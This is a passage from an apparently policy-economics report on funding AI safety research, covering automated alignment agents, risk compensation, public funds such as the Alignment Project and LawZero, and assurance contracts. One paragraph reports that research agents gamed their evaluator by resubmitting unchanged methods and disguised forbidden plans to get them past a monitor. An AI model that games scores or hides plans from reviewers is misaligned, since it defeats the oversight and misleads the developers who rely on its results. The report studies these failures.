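Compute becomes more valuable if it can do the researchers' work as well as run their experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents for this purpose from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten known failures:

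- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score from a separate evaluator. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that damaged the small model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for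 further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and in all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results. But the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, whereas the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates the winning method's quality, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of easily repeated trials than for agents having better ideas.

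Such trials are cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs add about $190 if chips rent for $2.50 an hour. The total of $1,150 is about what one human idea costs if it takes a researcher eight hours. At these rates, $50 million would buy about 330,000 hours of human work, or 170 people for a year. Or it could buy 12.5 million agent hours, enough to run more than 1,400 agents around the clock for a year, though the chips for their experiments would cost extra.

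In the production function, automation lets compute raise output both directly and by running more agents. If b is 0.3 and people do all the work, doubling compute adds 23 per cent to output. If agents do half the work, doubling compute also doubles their number, so labour rises by half and output by 64 per cent. If agents do all the work, output doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research similarly, with compute running automated researchers beside a fixed human staff, but warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold back progress. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute developers already use for automated research.

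The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had clear targets because each failure already had public tests, but much of safety research lacks such targets. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on vaguer questions, agents may produce results that look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. Checking such work takes skilled people, so automation could leave human reviewers as the scarce input.

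Monitors in the study also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study includes one test closer to commercial practice. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version reached 65 per cent on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive further training on other tasks, and they expect harder failures to appear only in work that lasts for days. Each trial of those failures would need far more compute than a half-hour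 run on one chip.

### Safety results that speed up capabilities

Some safety research is dual-use, meaning it also advances capabilities. A method that stops a model from making unsupported claims, one of the failures the agents worked on, also makes the model a better research assistant. Developers could use such results to reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to make models with those capabilities safe. Publicly funded results would speed up every developer that read them.

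We can use Gan's numbers to estimate roughly how serious a problem it is if safety research also speeds up capability research. Under the constant customer-funded plan, one more point of safety compute cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.033, while one more point of capability compute adds 0.008. A point of safety compute would therefore have to speed up capability research as much as four extra points of capability compute before it did net harm. This margin is reassuring for most projects, and the reassurance doesn't depend on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes. Below about 16 per cent of that productivity, faster capability research lowers the hazard in the model because it shortens the exposure to state risk. But the calculation ignores any effect on rivals.

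*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes measuring how research affects both safety and capabilities, and favouring work that improves safety relative to capabilities. A team working on anomaly detection, the ability to spot unusual inputs, would check whether detection had improved by more than the model's general ability. A public funder could require this test in its grants. A programme can easily omit it. In the study of automated researchers, the evaluator rejected methods that made models less capable but placed no limit on methods that made them more capable.

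The measurement could be very valuable. Gan also considers a regulator who must choose one constant plan before knowing how safety research works. At worst, that plan leaves the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities would eliminate this gap, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

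### Safer methods and bolder developers

Research can also backfire when developers respond to a safer method by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modelled this in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model. For any given technology, a developer that wants more performance must accept less safety. A breakthrough eases this trade-off, so the developer can either keep the same performance with more safety or use the improvement to increase performance. Competition pushes it towards increasing performance.

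A simplified contest between two developers shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Each developer chooses a level of performance, p, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's system works safely with probability e^(−p/T), where T stands for the quality of safety methods. Each developer values only its own safe victory. Starting from equal positions, a small rise in p increases a developer's chance of winning at the proportional rate 1/(2p) and reduces its chance of safety at the rate 1/T. These balance at p = T/2. Now suppose that public research doubles T from 10 to 20:

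| | Performance of each developer | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 5 | 39% |
| After it, if performance stays the same | 5 | 22% |
| After it, once both developers respond | 10 | 39% |
| After it, if performance cannot exceed 6 | 6 | 26% |

Both developers double their performance, neither gains an advantage, and the chance of disaster returns to where it started.

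The racing model extended in the previous section gave a more hopeful result. A method that halved the speed a team had to give up for a given level of safety doubled its safety, because each team had a fixed capability and kept giving up the same amount of speed. The outcome depends on how developers use an improvement, which theory alone cannot determine. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If that limit stays the same, a better method leads to more safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that safety may become more expensive as performance rises, which makes it harder to stay safe while advancing. It also notes that buyers of some products, such as driverless cars, insist on both safety and performance.

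Safety improvements can be offset even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* examines a single laboratory and finds that its response can cancel part of a safety improvement, all of it, or more than all of it. Aviation provides an example of the last case. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early improvements made flying common enough for accidents to multiply, and later ones greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may have had a similar effect by making models more reliable and some laboratories therefore comfortable releasing more capable ones.

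The airline example also shows when compensation weakens. Flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money, so there is little to gain by giving up safety. Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about AI developers for whom more performance is prohibitively expensive. They cannot trade a safety improvement for performance, so risk falls. Small safety improvements are therefore most likely to fail to reduce risk when developers are already fairly cautious and can still increase performance. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in the competitive model, because it requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins.

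Gan's calculation leaves out risk compensation. In it, a regulator sets the allocation, the single developer has no aims of its own, and under the customer-funded plan every capability arrives on the same date as before. A government that pays for safety research but has no say over what developers release cannot count on the same reduction in risk. A limit on what developers may release would act like a performance boundary. In the two-developer example, a cap of 6 keeps most of the benefit, and the chance of disaster is 26 per cent instead of 39 per cent.

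## What have governments pooled for safety research so far?

Apart from the budgets of government institutes such as AISI, public support for safety research comes from a few programmes. Britain runs a joint grant fund and gives AISI priority on its public supercomputers. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time, Canada and Germany are jointly backing one laboratory, and the United States opened a smaller fund in 2023. Most of the money has been promised but not yet delivered. None of these programmes limits what developers may release.

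### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. The UK government announced more than £15 million for it in a press release of 30 July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for a share of up to £5 million in credits on Amazon's cloud service. Private investors would offer venture capital to start-ups. The AI Security Institute leads the project, and its first contributors included two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and some smaller private funds.

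The £15 million probably includes the credits, because the Government of Canada (2025) put the total at £15.9 million and named Amazon's cloud business among the investors. If so, the project began with about £11 million in cash and £5 million in computing time. Canada contributed C$1 million, or about £550,000 at the exchange rate in its announcement.

By 20 February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's pledge of £5.6 million made up about half of the increase. Microsoft and the Australian government also joined, though the department did not say how much Microsoft would give. OpenAI's pledge and Amazon's credits come to £10.6 million, or 39 per cent of the total if the credits count towards it. The announcements do not split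 the rest into public and private money, so the public share of this government-led fund is unclear. The department also dropped venture capital from its list of what the project offers and added mentoring by AISI's scientists.

Applicants propose their own projects, and an advisory board guides the fund. The board includes Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who founded LawZero, the laboratory that Canada and Germany are backing. Other members are university researchers, a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research.

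The first awards, in February 2026, went to 60 projects across eight countries. If they used the whole £27 million, the average project received £450,000 in cash and compute. The true average is probably lower, since the department planned to open a second round that summer and may have kept some of the money for it. On these figures, Canada's contribution would fund roughly one project.

Amazon's credits are enough for serious experiments on models of moderate size. At the rate of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, £5 million buys about 2.7 million chip-hours, or 45,000 for each of 60 projects if divided equally. A team that needed 30 training runs to test one technique could give each run eight chips for nearly eight days. The runs would have to be shorter if Amazon charges more than $2.50. Many university groups could not afford even half this much computing time, though it is still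 far too little to train a large model from scratch 30 times.

The February figures cover funding and awards, and it was too early for findings. Eight months later, in October 2026, many of the teams would still have been hiring researchers or running their first experiments. The number of projects therefore shows that the fund can attract contributors and distribute grants, but it is weak evidence of the research's quality.

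### Britain's public supercomputers

AIRR, the public computing service for AI research, includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* reported that Nvidia supplied 5,000 of its Grace Hopper chips for Isambard-AI. If run continuously, those chips would provide 43.8 million chip-hours a year, which would cost about $110 million to rent at $2.50 per chip-hour.

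If we count only Isambard, the promised twentyfold expansion would give AIRR the equivalent of about 100,000 of its present chips. SpaceXAI says its Colossus supercomputer already has ten times as many. The comparison is rough because newer chips do more work than older ones, but it suggests that even the expanded AIRR will be much smaller than a leading company's current machines.

Safety research will get only part of that capacity, because AISI shares the machines with other users. AISI values its priority access at more than £1.5 billion, enough to rent all of Isambard's chips for 18 years. That seems too high for the machines now running, so the valuation probably includes equipment not yet built, such as the exascale machine that ministers cancelled in 2024 and revived in 2025.

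The value of AISI's access depends on how much of it AISI uses. If AISI used a tenth of Isambard all year, it would use 500 chips for a total of about 4.4 million chip-hours, worth $11 million at the same rental price. That would be a large supply for an institute with somewhat more than 100 technical staff, but it is less than 1% of £1.5 billion. The number of chip-hours that safety researchers use each year would be a better measure of the state's contribution.

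### Nvidia's donation of computing time

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That is $50 million a year, enough to rent 2,280 chips at $2.50 an hour each. The hypothetical programme described earlier would rent the same number, and Isambard has a little over twice as many. The pledge's annual value is also about 60 per cent of the £60 million a year that the British government plans to spend on AISI.

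The number of chips depends on how Nvidia values its gift. If it counts computing time at $5 an hour, the donation shrinks to about 1,140 chips. If rental prices fall over the five years, the same $50 million will buy more time in later years. Researchers would therefore learn more from a promise of chip-hours on a specific chip than from a dollar figure.

Nvidia plans to pay for computing time at British data centres run by its cloud partners, companies that rent out its chips. When it announced the donation, it had not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms, and it did not say who would decide which researchers get computing time or when they could start. In the announcement's legal notice, Nvidia warned that the donation's value, timing and delivery might differ from what it had described. Listed companies often publish such warnings, so this one doesn't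 suggest that Nvidia intends to back out, but it is a reason not to count the $250 million as spent.

Most of the computing time will go to the wider British research community. Two new laboratories and Imperial College London will share the rest, worth less than $25 million a year. Nvidia did not say how they would divide it.

The laboratories' names and aims cover more than safety research. The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by the University of Oxford, works on AI systems that learn, adapt and operate alongside people. Its founding director, Jakob Foerster, says the donation will help it explore transparent approaches with governance built in from the start. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London (UCL), studies new open-source designs for AI systems and cheaper or simpler ways to build and use them. Imperial will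 work on safety engineering and robotics.

Much of this could be dual-use research. A system that keeps learning after its release might become better at following people's wishes, but it would also become more capable, and its behaviour could drift from what its developers tested. Nvidia says the donated time is only for safety and security. Applying that rule to individual projects will often be difficult because the laboratories have such broad aims.

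The planned topics include secure agents, the security of openly available models, and protection against real-world threats. Researchers will build benchmarks and sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can act without affecting outside systems. Some of this work will use OpenShell and Sentry, two Nvidia security products. Studies of those products could help everyone who uses them, but would also save Nvidia some testing costs.

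The donation does not include salaries. Nvidia is offering computing capacity rather than grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). It also plans commercial investments in five British start-ups, whose work ranges from quantum error correction to research on neurodegenerative diseases, but these do not add to the safety budget.

Someone else therefore has to pay the people who will use the chips. If each researcher kept eight chips busy, 2,280 chips would need 285 researchers. At an assumed cost of £100,000 a person, the Alignment Project's whole £27 million would pay for 270 of them for one year. Researchers who train larger models would need more than eight chips each, so fewer people could keep all the donated chips busy. Even so, Britain would need to fund researchers in each of the five years to make full use of the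 free chips.

Free chips also do not give researchers access to private models. In Gan's model, a programme of this size lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, but the model assumes such access, so the estimate is generous for this donation.

CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* attributes the pledge's timing partly to growing scrutiny of AI safety after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents. It also notes that Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so British researchers will usually need a foreign company's permission to work on a frontier model.

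### Canada and Germany's support for LawZero

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, in June 2025. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that his government had signed a letter of intent to back the laboratory (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). LawZero was then trying to raise enough money to grow to more than 200 staff. That month Canada and Germany also named LawZero as a possible area for cooperation in a joint declaration on AI (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*).

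On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced the funding, which LawZero (2026) describes as a commitment of up to C$300 million. That is about £165 million at the exchange rate in Canada's 2025 announcement. Each country is to pay half. Germany's half is €100 million, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, gives Canada's share as C$150 million and converts Germany's to more than C$160 million. Those shares add up to slightly more than the official total, probably because of rounding or a different exchange rate.

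The announced amount is up to C$300 million, and the announcements do not include a payment schedule or specify what LawZero must achieve to receive the full amount. Some press coverage treated the money as already in hand, including a report in BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, that LawZero had secured C$300 million. The announcements call the money funding or investment. It is more likely to be a grant than an equity stake, because LawZero is a non-profit with no shares to sell, though the governments could still attach conditions.

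One condition on how LawZero spends the money is public. Germany's ministry for digital affairs says its share will support research and development at LawZero's new Berlin office. LawZero will set up its own computing facility in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. Any public money for the chips therefore seems more likely to come from Canada's share, although LawZero also has private donors.

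LawZero is using this support to develop Scientist AI, a system meant to explain its reasoning and make evidence-based judgments without having goals of its own. Most companies are instead building agents that pursue goals, such as completing a software project or booking a trip. LawZero hopes to use Scientist AI to speed up scientific research and to monitor agents built by others.

A monitor of this kind could estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. For example, if an agent asks to run a command on a hospital's computers and the operator has set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the risk of serious harm, the monitor would block the command if it estimated the risk at 1 in 50. Because the monitor isn't trying to finish the agent's task, it should be less likely to allow a dangerous shortcut.

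The monitor's estimates would have to be good, however. It might miss the danger in a plan that only a more capable system could understand, and a cautious monitor might block so many harmless actions that customers switched it off. Even a system without goals could give wrong answers if it had learned something false. LawZero will need to show that Scientist AI can judge the actions of agents at least as capable as today's best ones. In September 2026, LawZero was still describing the benefits of Scientist AI as things it expected to deliver.

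As a rough budget, suppose LawZero employs 200 people for five years at C$200,000 each per year, including offices and overheads. That comes to C$200 million and leaves C$100 million, or about US$74 million, for computing. At US$2.50 an hour per chip, this would rent about 670 chips for the same five years. That would be enough to retrain and test existing open models, but far too few to train a competitor to the leading companies' systems. Public money on this scale therefore fits the plan for a monitor much better than the plan for an alternative to frontier AI. LawZero has not said how large its facility will be, and private donations could make it larger.

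The two governments have chosen an organisation and one research approach, but do not appear to be choosing individual experiments. LawZero has an independent board and says its non-profit structure protects it from market and government pressure. Having two governments as major funders will test that claim.

Backing one approach is also riskier than spreading the money. The commitment is six times the Alignment Project's £27 million, which supports 60 projects. If Scientist AI fails, much of what LawZero learns may be useful only for similar designs. But grants of a few hundred thousand pounds cannot pay for building and running a new kind of AI system, which takes a large team several years. The commitment makes more sense alongside a fund for smaller projects than as a country's whole safety budget.

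### An earlier American fund

Governments and philanthropists had already pooled money for safety research on a smaller scale. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It offered $20 million, about as much as the Alignment Project had at its launch. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that October. It chose among university researchers' proposals through its usual peer review.

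The programme's rule on dual-use research excluded proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks. A proposal to help a driverless car recognise an unfamiliar situation could qualify, while one that only made the car better at reading road signs probably could not. The managers of Nvidia's donation could adopt a similar rule to help them decide what counts as safety research at BOLD and SOFAIR.

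This is also the only grant programme in the group that is old enough for a serious review of its results. Such a review would have to examine whether anyone outside the universities used the researchers' methods, as well as how many papers they published.

### Promises and spending

The programmes differ in how they supply resources and in how far they have turned announcements into research.

| Programme | Who pays | Cash or compute | Who chooses the research | Amount announced | Stage reached |
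|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Both | AISI leads, with an advisory board | More than £27 million | 60 projects awarded in February 2026 |
| AIRR | British taxpayers | Compute | AISI for its own work, public funders for other users | AISI values its access at more than £1.5 billion | Isambard running, expansion promised |
| Nvidia's donation | Nvidia | Compute | Not announced | $250 million over five years | Pledge, with providers and terms open |
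| LawZero | Canada and Germany, beside private donors | Cash, partly for a new computing facility | LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Funding announced in September 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and Open Philanthropy | Cash | NSF, through peer review | $20 million | $10.9 million awarded in October 2023 |

The Alignment Project, Nvidia's donation and the LawZero commitment add up to about £380 million at recent exchange rates. Almost half of that is Nvidia's private donation, not government spending. The total also combines cash with computing time at the donor's own valuation, and the payments will fall in different years.

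Only the Alignment Project has awarded grants to a set of separate research projects, and its £27 million is about 7 per cent of the £380 million total. The rest is a donation whose terms were still open in October 2026 and a commitment to LawZero with a maximum but no published schedule. Funders often pay research grants in instalments, so some of the awarded money may also be unspent. Spending by autumn 2026 was therefore probably a small part of the total.

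The amounts may also overstate how much new money the programmes have raised. Schmidt Sciences supports both the Alignment Project and LawZero, and Nvidia was already one of LawZero's donors. If a donor moves money from its own safety grants into a joint programme, the programme grows but total spending on safety research does not. To measure the increase, we would need to know what the contributors would have spent otherwise, which we cannot learn from their announcements.

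### From research to lower risk

A grant lowers risk only if it leads to research that would not have happened anyway, the research produces a method that works, and developers adopt the method without taking enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit. The published figures for these programmes mostly cover inputs such as money, chips and awards.

AISI could check whether its grants lead to additional research by comparing the applicants it narrowly funded with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be of similar quality, so a large difference in their later work would probably be due to the grant. If the rejected teams found other funding and produced the same research, the programme would have achieved little. This comparison works better with hundreds of applicants than with a few dozen, and it would not work for LawZero, where the governments funded a single laboratory.

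Adoption is harder to observe. A developer may use a published method without announcing it, or announce it and apply it only to some products. Funders could ask companies that contribute to the Alignment Project to report which of its methods they use. This would cover several important developers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Even if developers widely adopt a safety method, total accidents could rise, as they did in early aviation. Suppose a new method cuts a dangerous failure from 4 to 1 in every 1,000 tasks that agents carry out, and developers responsible for half of all tasks adopt it. The average falls to 2.5 failures per 1,000 tasks. If greater confidence in agents then doubles the number of tasks, total failures rise from 4 in 1,000 tasks to 5 in 2,000, even though the average task is safer. A laboratory test would show only the fall from 4 to 1.

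AISI is in a better position than most funders to track a method from funding to use, because it leads the Alignment Project and also tests leading models before their release. It could run the same test on a developer's models before and after the developer adopted a method from the project. It would still need the company to report how many tasks the released models perform and how often they fail.

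## Why do contributors fail to pool even when all would gain?

Developers and donors can fail to set up a joint programme even when it would benefit them all. They may hope to use the results without contributing, fear that others will not contribute, disagree over shares and control, or doubt that anyone will keep their promises. These obstacles need different remedies. For example, a refund guarantee addresses the fear that others will not contribute, but it does not discourage free-riding.

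### A cluster that needs five payments

Suppose five developers consider building a shared cluster for safety experiments. It would cost $100 million, and each developer would pay $20 million. The finished cluster would be worth $40 million to each of them, and an unfinished one would be worth nothing.

| What the other four do | Gain from paying | Gain from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| All four pay | 20 | 0 |
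| At least one does not pay | −20 | 0 |

If all five developers pay, each gains 20, so none has a reason to withdraw. If nobody pays, a developer that paid alone would lose 20, so none has a reason to start. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Nobody can free-ride, since the cluster needs every payment. Paying makes sense for a developer only if there is a better than even chance that all four others will pay. If they decide independently, it has to be at least 84 per cent sure of each one.

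In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) distinguished free-riding from the fear that too few others will contribute. He used the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. Even people who would never knowingly live off their neighbours' work will stay at home if they expect too few others to come, because their labour would be wasted if the dike were too low to stop the river.

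OpenAI complained of a similar uncertainty in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. The company says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its example is its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models that September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that wants shared standards has an interest in stressing that disadvantage, and the pause was not a payment into a joint fund. Still, OpenAI was in much the same position as a developer that has paid its 20 and cannot see what the other four are doing.

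Under an assurance contract, a trustee holds the money and refunds it if the total falls short of 100. A developer that pays then gains 20 if everyone joins and loses nothing otherwise. But joining also takes lawyers' and managers' time. If that time costs 1, a developer still loses by joining when the others stay out, so nobody joining remains a stable outcome. The refund makes it much easier to move from that outcome to one where everyone joins, though, because a developer now needs to be only 47 per cent sure that each of the others will join.

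A government can act as the trustee at little cost. It can also make a credible first payment. If it pays 20 and asks the five developers for 20 each, the cluster needs only four of their payments, so one developer can stay out. If it instead uses its 20 to cut each developer's payment to 16, the cluster still needs all five. Without a refund, each developer would then still have to be 80 per cent sure that each of the others would pay, so the subsidy lowers the confidence required by much less than the refund does.

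Refunds also fail when nobody knows how much money is enough. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which joint investment collapsed once players were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, although they preferred to cooperate. Suppose the developers know only that the cluster will cost between 40 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If all five pay, they will still certainly have enough, and the cluster is cheaper on average than before. But a developer that stays out while the other four pay has a two-thirds chance of getting the cluster free, for an expected gain of 26.7, compared with 20 if it pays. A government can reduce this uncertainty by publishing a specification and a firm price for the machine, but it cannot say how much compute a working safety method will take.

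### When four payments are enough

If the cluster costs 80, four payments of 20 complete it. Once four developers have paid, the fifth gains 40 by staying out and only 20 by paying. A refund makes no difference to the fifth developer, because the project goes ahead anyway.

Each developer would prefer to stay out while the others pay. Suppose they decide independently, with a refund if too few pay. If each pays with a probability of 80 per cent, none can do better by changing its own probability. About 26 per cent of the time, fewer than the required four pay, and the group goes without a cluster that costs 80 and is worth 200 to its members.

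Under Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, if too few people sign, a sponsor pays those who did a bonus on top of their refund. In the example of the cluster that costs 100 and needs all five payments, if the sponsor offers a bonus of 5, a developer that signs gains 20 if the others sign and 5 if they don't. A developer that refuses gains nothing either way, so signing is best whatever the others do. If all five value the cluster at 40 and understand the terms, the sponsor never has to pay the bonus. A government could be the sponsor. The most it could owe is 20, if one developer refused, but ministers would then have to justify paying four technology companies for a project that failed.

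The bonus ends free-riding only if the contract requires everyone to sign. If four signatures suffice, the fifth developer still does better by staying out. In Tabarrok's model, exactly as many people contribute as the contract requires, so the good still gets built. Requiring everyone to sign lets any developer block the cluster, and one who values it at less than 20 might do so.

A sponsor therefore has to know roughly what the good is worth to each party. Tabarrok calculated that if the sponsor doesn't know this, and people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time, even for a good that costs nothing to produce. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value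 a good above a known minimum. Five developers are easier to study than thousands of strangers, but they are also better at hiding how much they value the good.

The contracts have done well in laboratories. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in which the contracts increased the supply of public goods. Tabarrok has since run experiments with both researchers and says in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work. He invented the mechanism, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Companies deciding whether to spend $20 million alongside their rivals may also behave differently from people in an experiment.

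Taxation is a blunter remedy because nobody can opt out. But a government can tax only companies within its reach, so foreign developers can still use the published results for free.

### Public money that replaces private money

Taxation can also displace money that contributors would have given anyway. In 1983 Peter Warr showed that moving income from one contributor to another leaves total spending on a public good unchanged, as long as both keep contributing. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised this neutrality result in 1986. The result also applies when a government taxes the contributors and buys the good itself, because each contributor cuts its own payment by the amount of its tax.

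In the earlier underfunding example, each of the five developers gains 4√S from total research spending S, and together they voluntarily spend 4. Suppose each pays 0.8. If the government taxes each developer 0.5 and spends the proceeds on research, each cuts its own payment to 0.3. Public spending is then 2.5 and private spending is 1.5, so the total is still 4.

Neutrality fails once the tax is larger than the payment it replaces. A tax of 2 on each developer raises 10. The developers stop making their voluntary payments, which totalled 4, but research funding still rises to 10. A public programme of 400 would displace the same 4, or 1 per cent of its budget. Crowding out is therefore a serious problem when a public fund is about as large as the private funding it joins, but a minor one when the fund is much larger.

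Crowding out is also usually incomplete when the tax falls on people who gave nothing. The contributors are then better off, so they normally cut their giving by less than the government adds. (The developers in the example would cut theirs by the full amount, because their gain from research does not depend on their wealth.) The result also assumes that contributors care only about the total. A philanthropist who takes satisfaction in giving, or a company that wants credit for its donation, won't see a government grant as a perfect substitute. These exceptions probably apply to much of safety funding, so full crowding out seems unlikely, but partial crowding out is hard to rule out.

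With a matching grant that adds a government dollar to every private dollar, a developer's dollar buys two dollars of research. The developers in the example then keep contributing until another dollar of research is worth only 50 cents to a single developer, which happens at a total of 16.

| Public money per private dollar | Private spending | Public spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
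| $1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| $4 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| $9 | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Paying 8 as a match produces a total of 16, while an ordinary grant of 8 would have replaced all the private money and left the total at 8. With logarithmic returns the response is weaker, and a one-for-one match leaves private spending at 4 and raises the total to 8. In both versions a nine-to-one match reaches the planner's optimum, because everyone together gains ten times as much as one developer.

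Companies can exploit government matching funds by relabelling work they already do. A developer that spends $50 million on its own safety team could claim that spending as its contribution and collect another $50 million without doing any more research. The government can reduce this by matching only cash paid into a common fund, or chip-hours that outsiders use. Even then, it can't easily tell whether the company cut its own safety budget to make the payment.

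### Shares and control

Equal payments of 20 are only one way to divide the cost of the cluster. No one is worse off as long as nobody pays more than 40, so each developer has a reason to bargain for a smaller share. If one offers only 5, the other four can pay 23.75 each and still gain 16.25 each. If all five offer only 5, the total is 25, which is too little to pay for the cluster.

Companies may also avoid saying what terms they would accept. Mengesha, writing about safety policies for AI crises, observes that vague commitments preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Companies also resist costly measures unless the rules seem fair and apply equally to their rivals. Both points also apply to splitting the cost of a shared computer.

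Control matters because the cluster's value to each member depends on what runs on it. Suppose three members want to test monitors for AI agents and two want to make open models harder to misuse. If the cluster runs only the first kind of experiment, it might be worth 50 to each of the three and 15 to each of the two. The total value is 180, well above the cost of 100, but the two will refuse to pay an equal share of 20 for something worth 15 to them. They might agree to pay 10 each if the others paid about 27 each, or if they got some of the cluster's time for their own work.

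A government can end some of these disputes by publishing a formula, such as payments in proportion to revenue, and by casting the deciding vote on machine time. But it cannot observe what the cluster is worth to each company, so a member may owe more under the formula than it would gain. That member would leave a voluntary programme.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Contributors who have agreed on shares still have to deliver them. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

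OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20 per cent. Managers set compute budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Some of the sources said the team lost its only effective advocate when Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, stopped working at the company after the failed attempt to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. A team of 25 might not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips, but it asked for more than it received.

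The promise was also hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or most of the total in the fourth year. The promise was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's compute as the company grew. Suppose that amount was 100 units and OpenAI owed the team 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent by the fourth.

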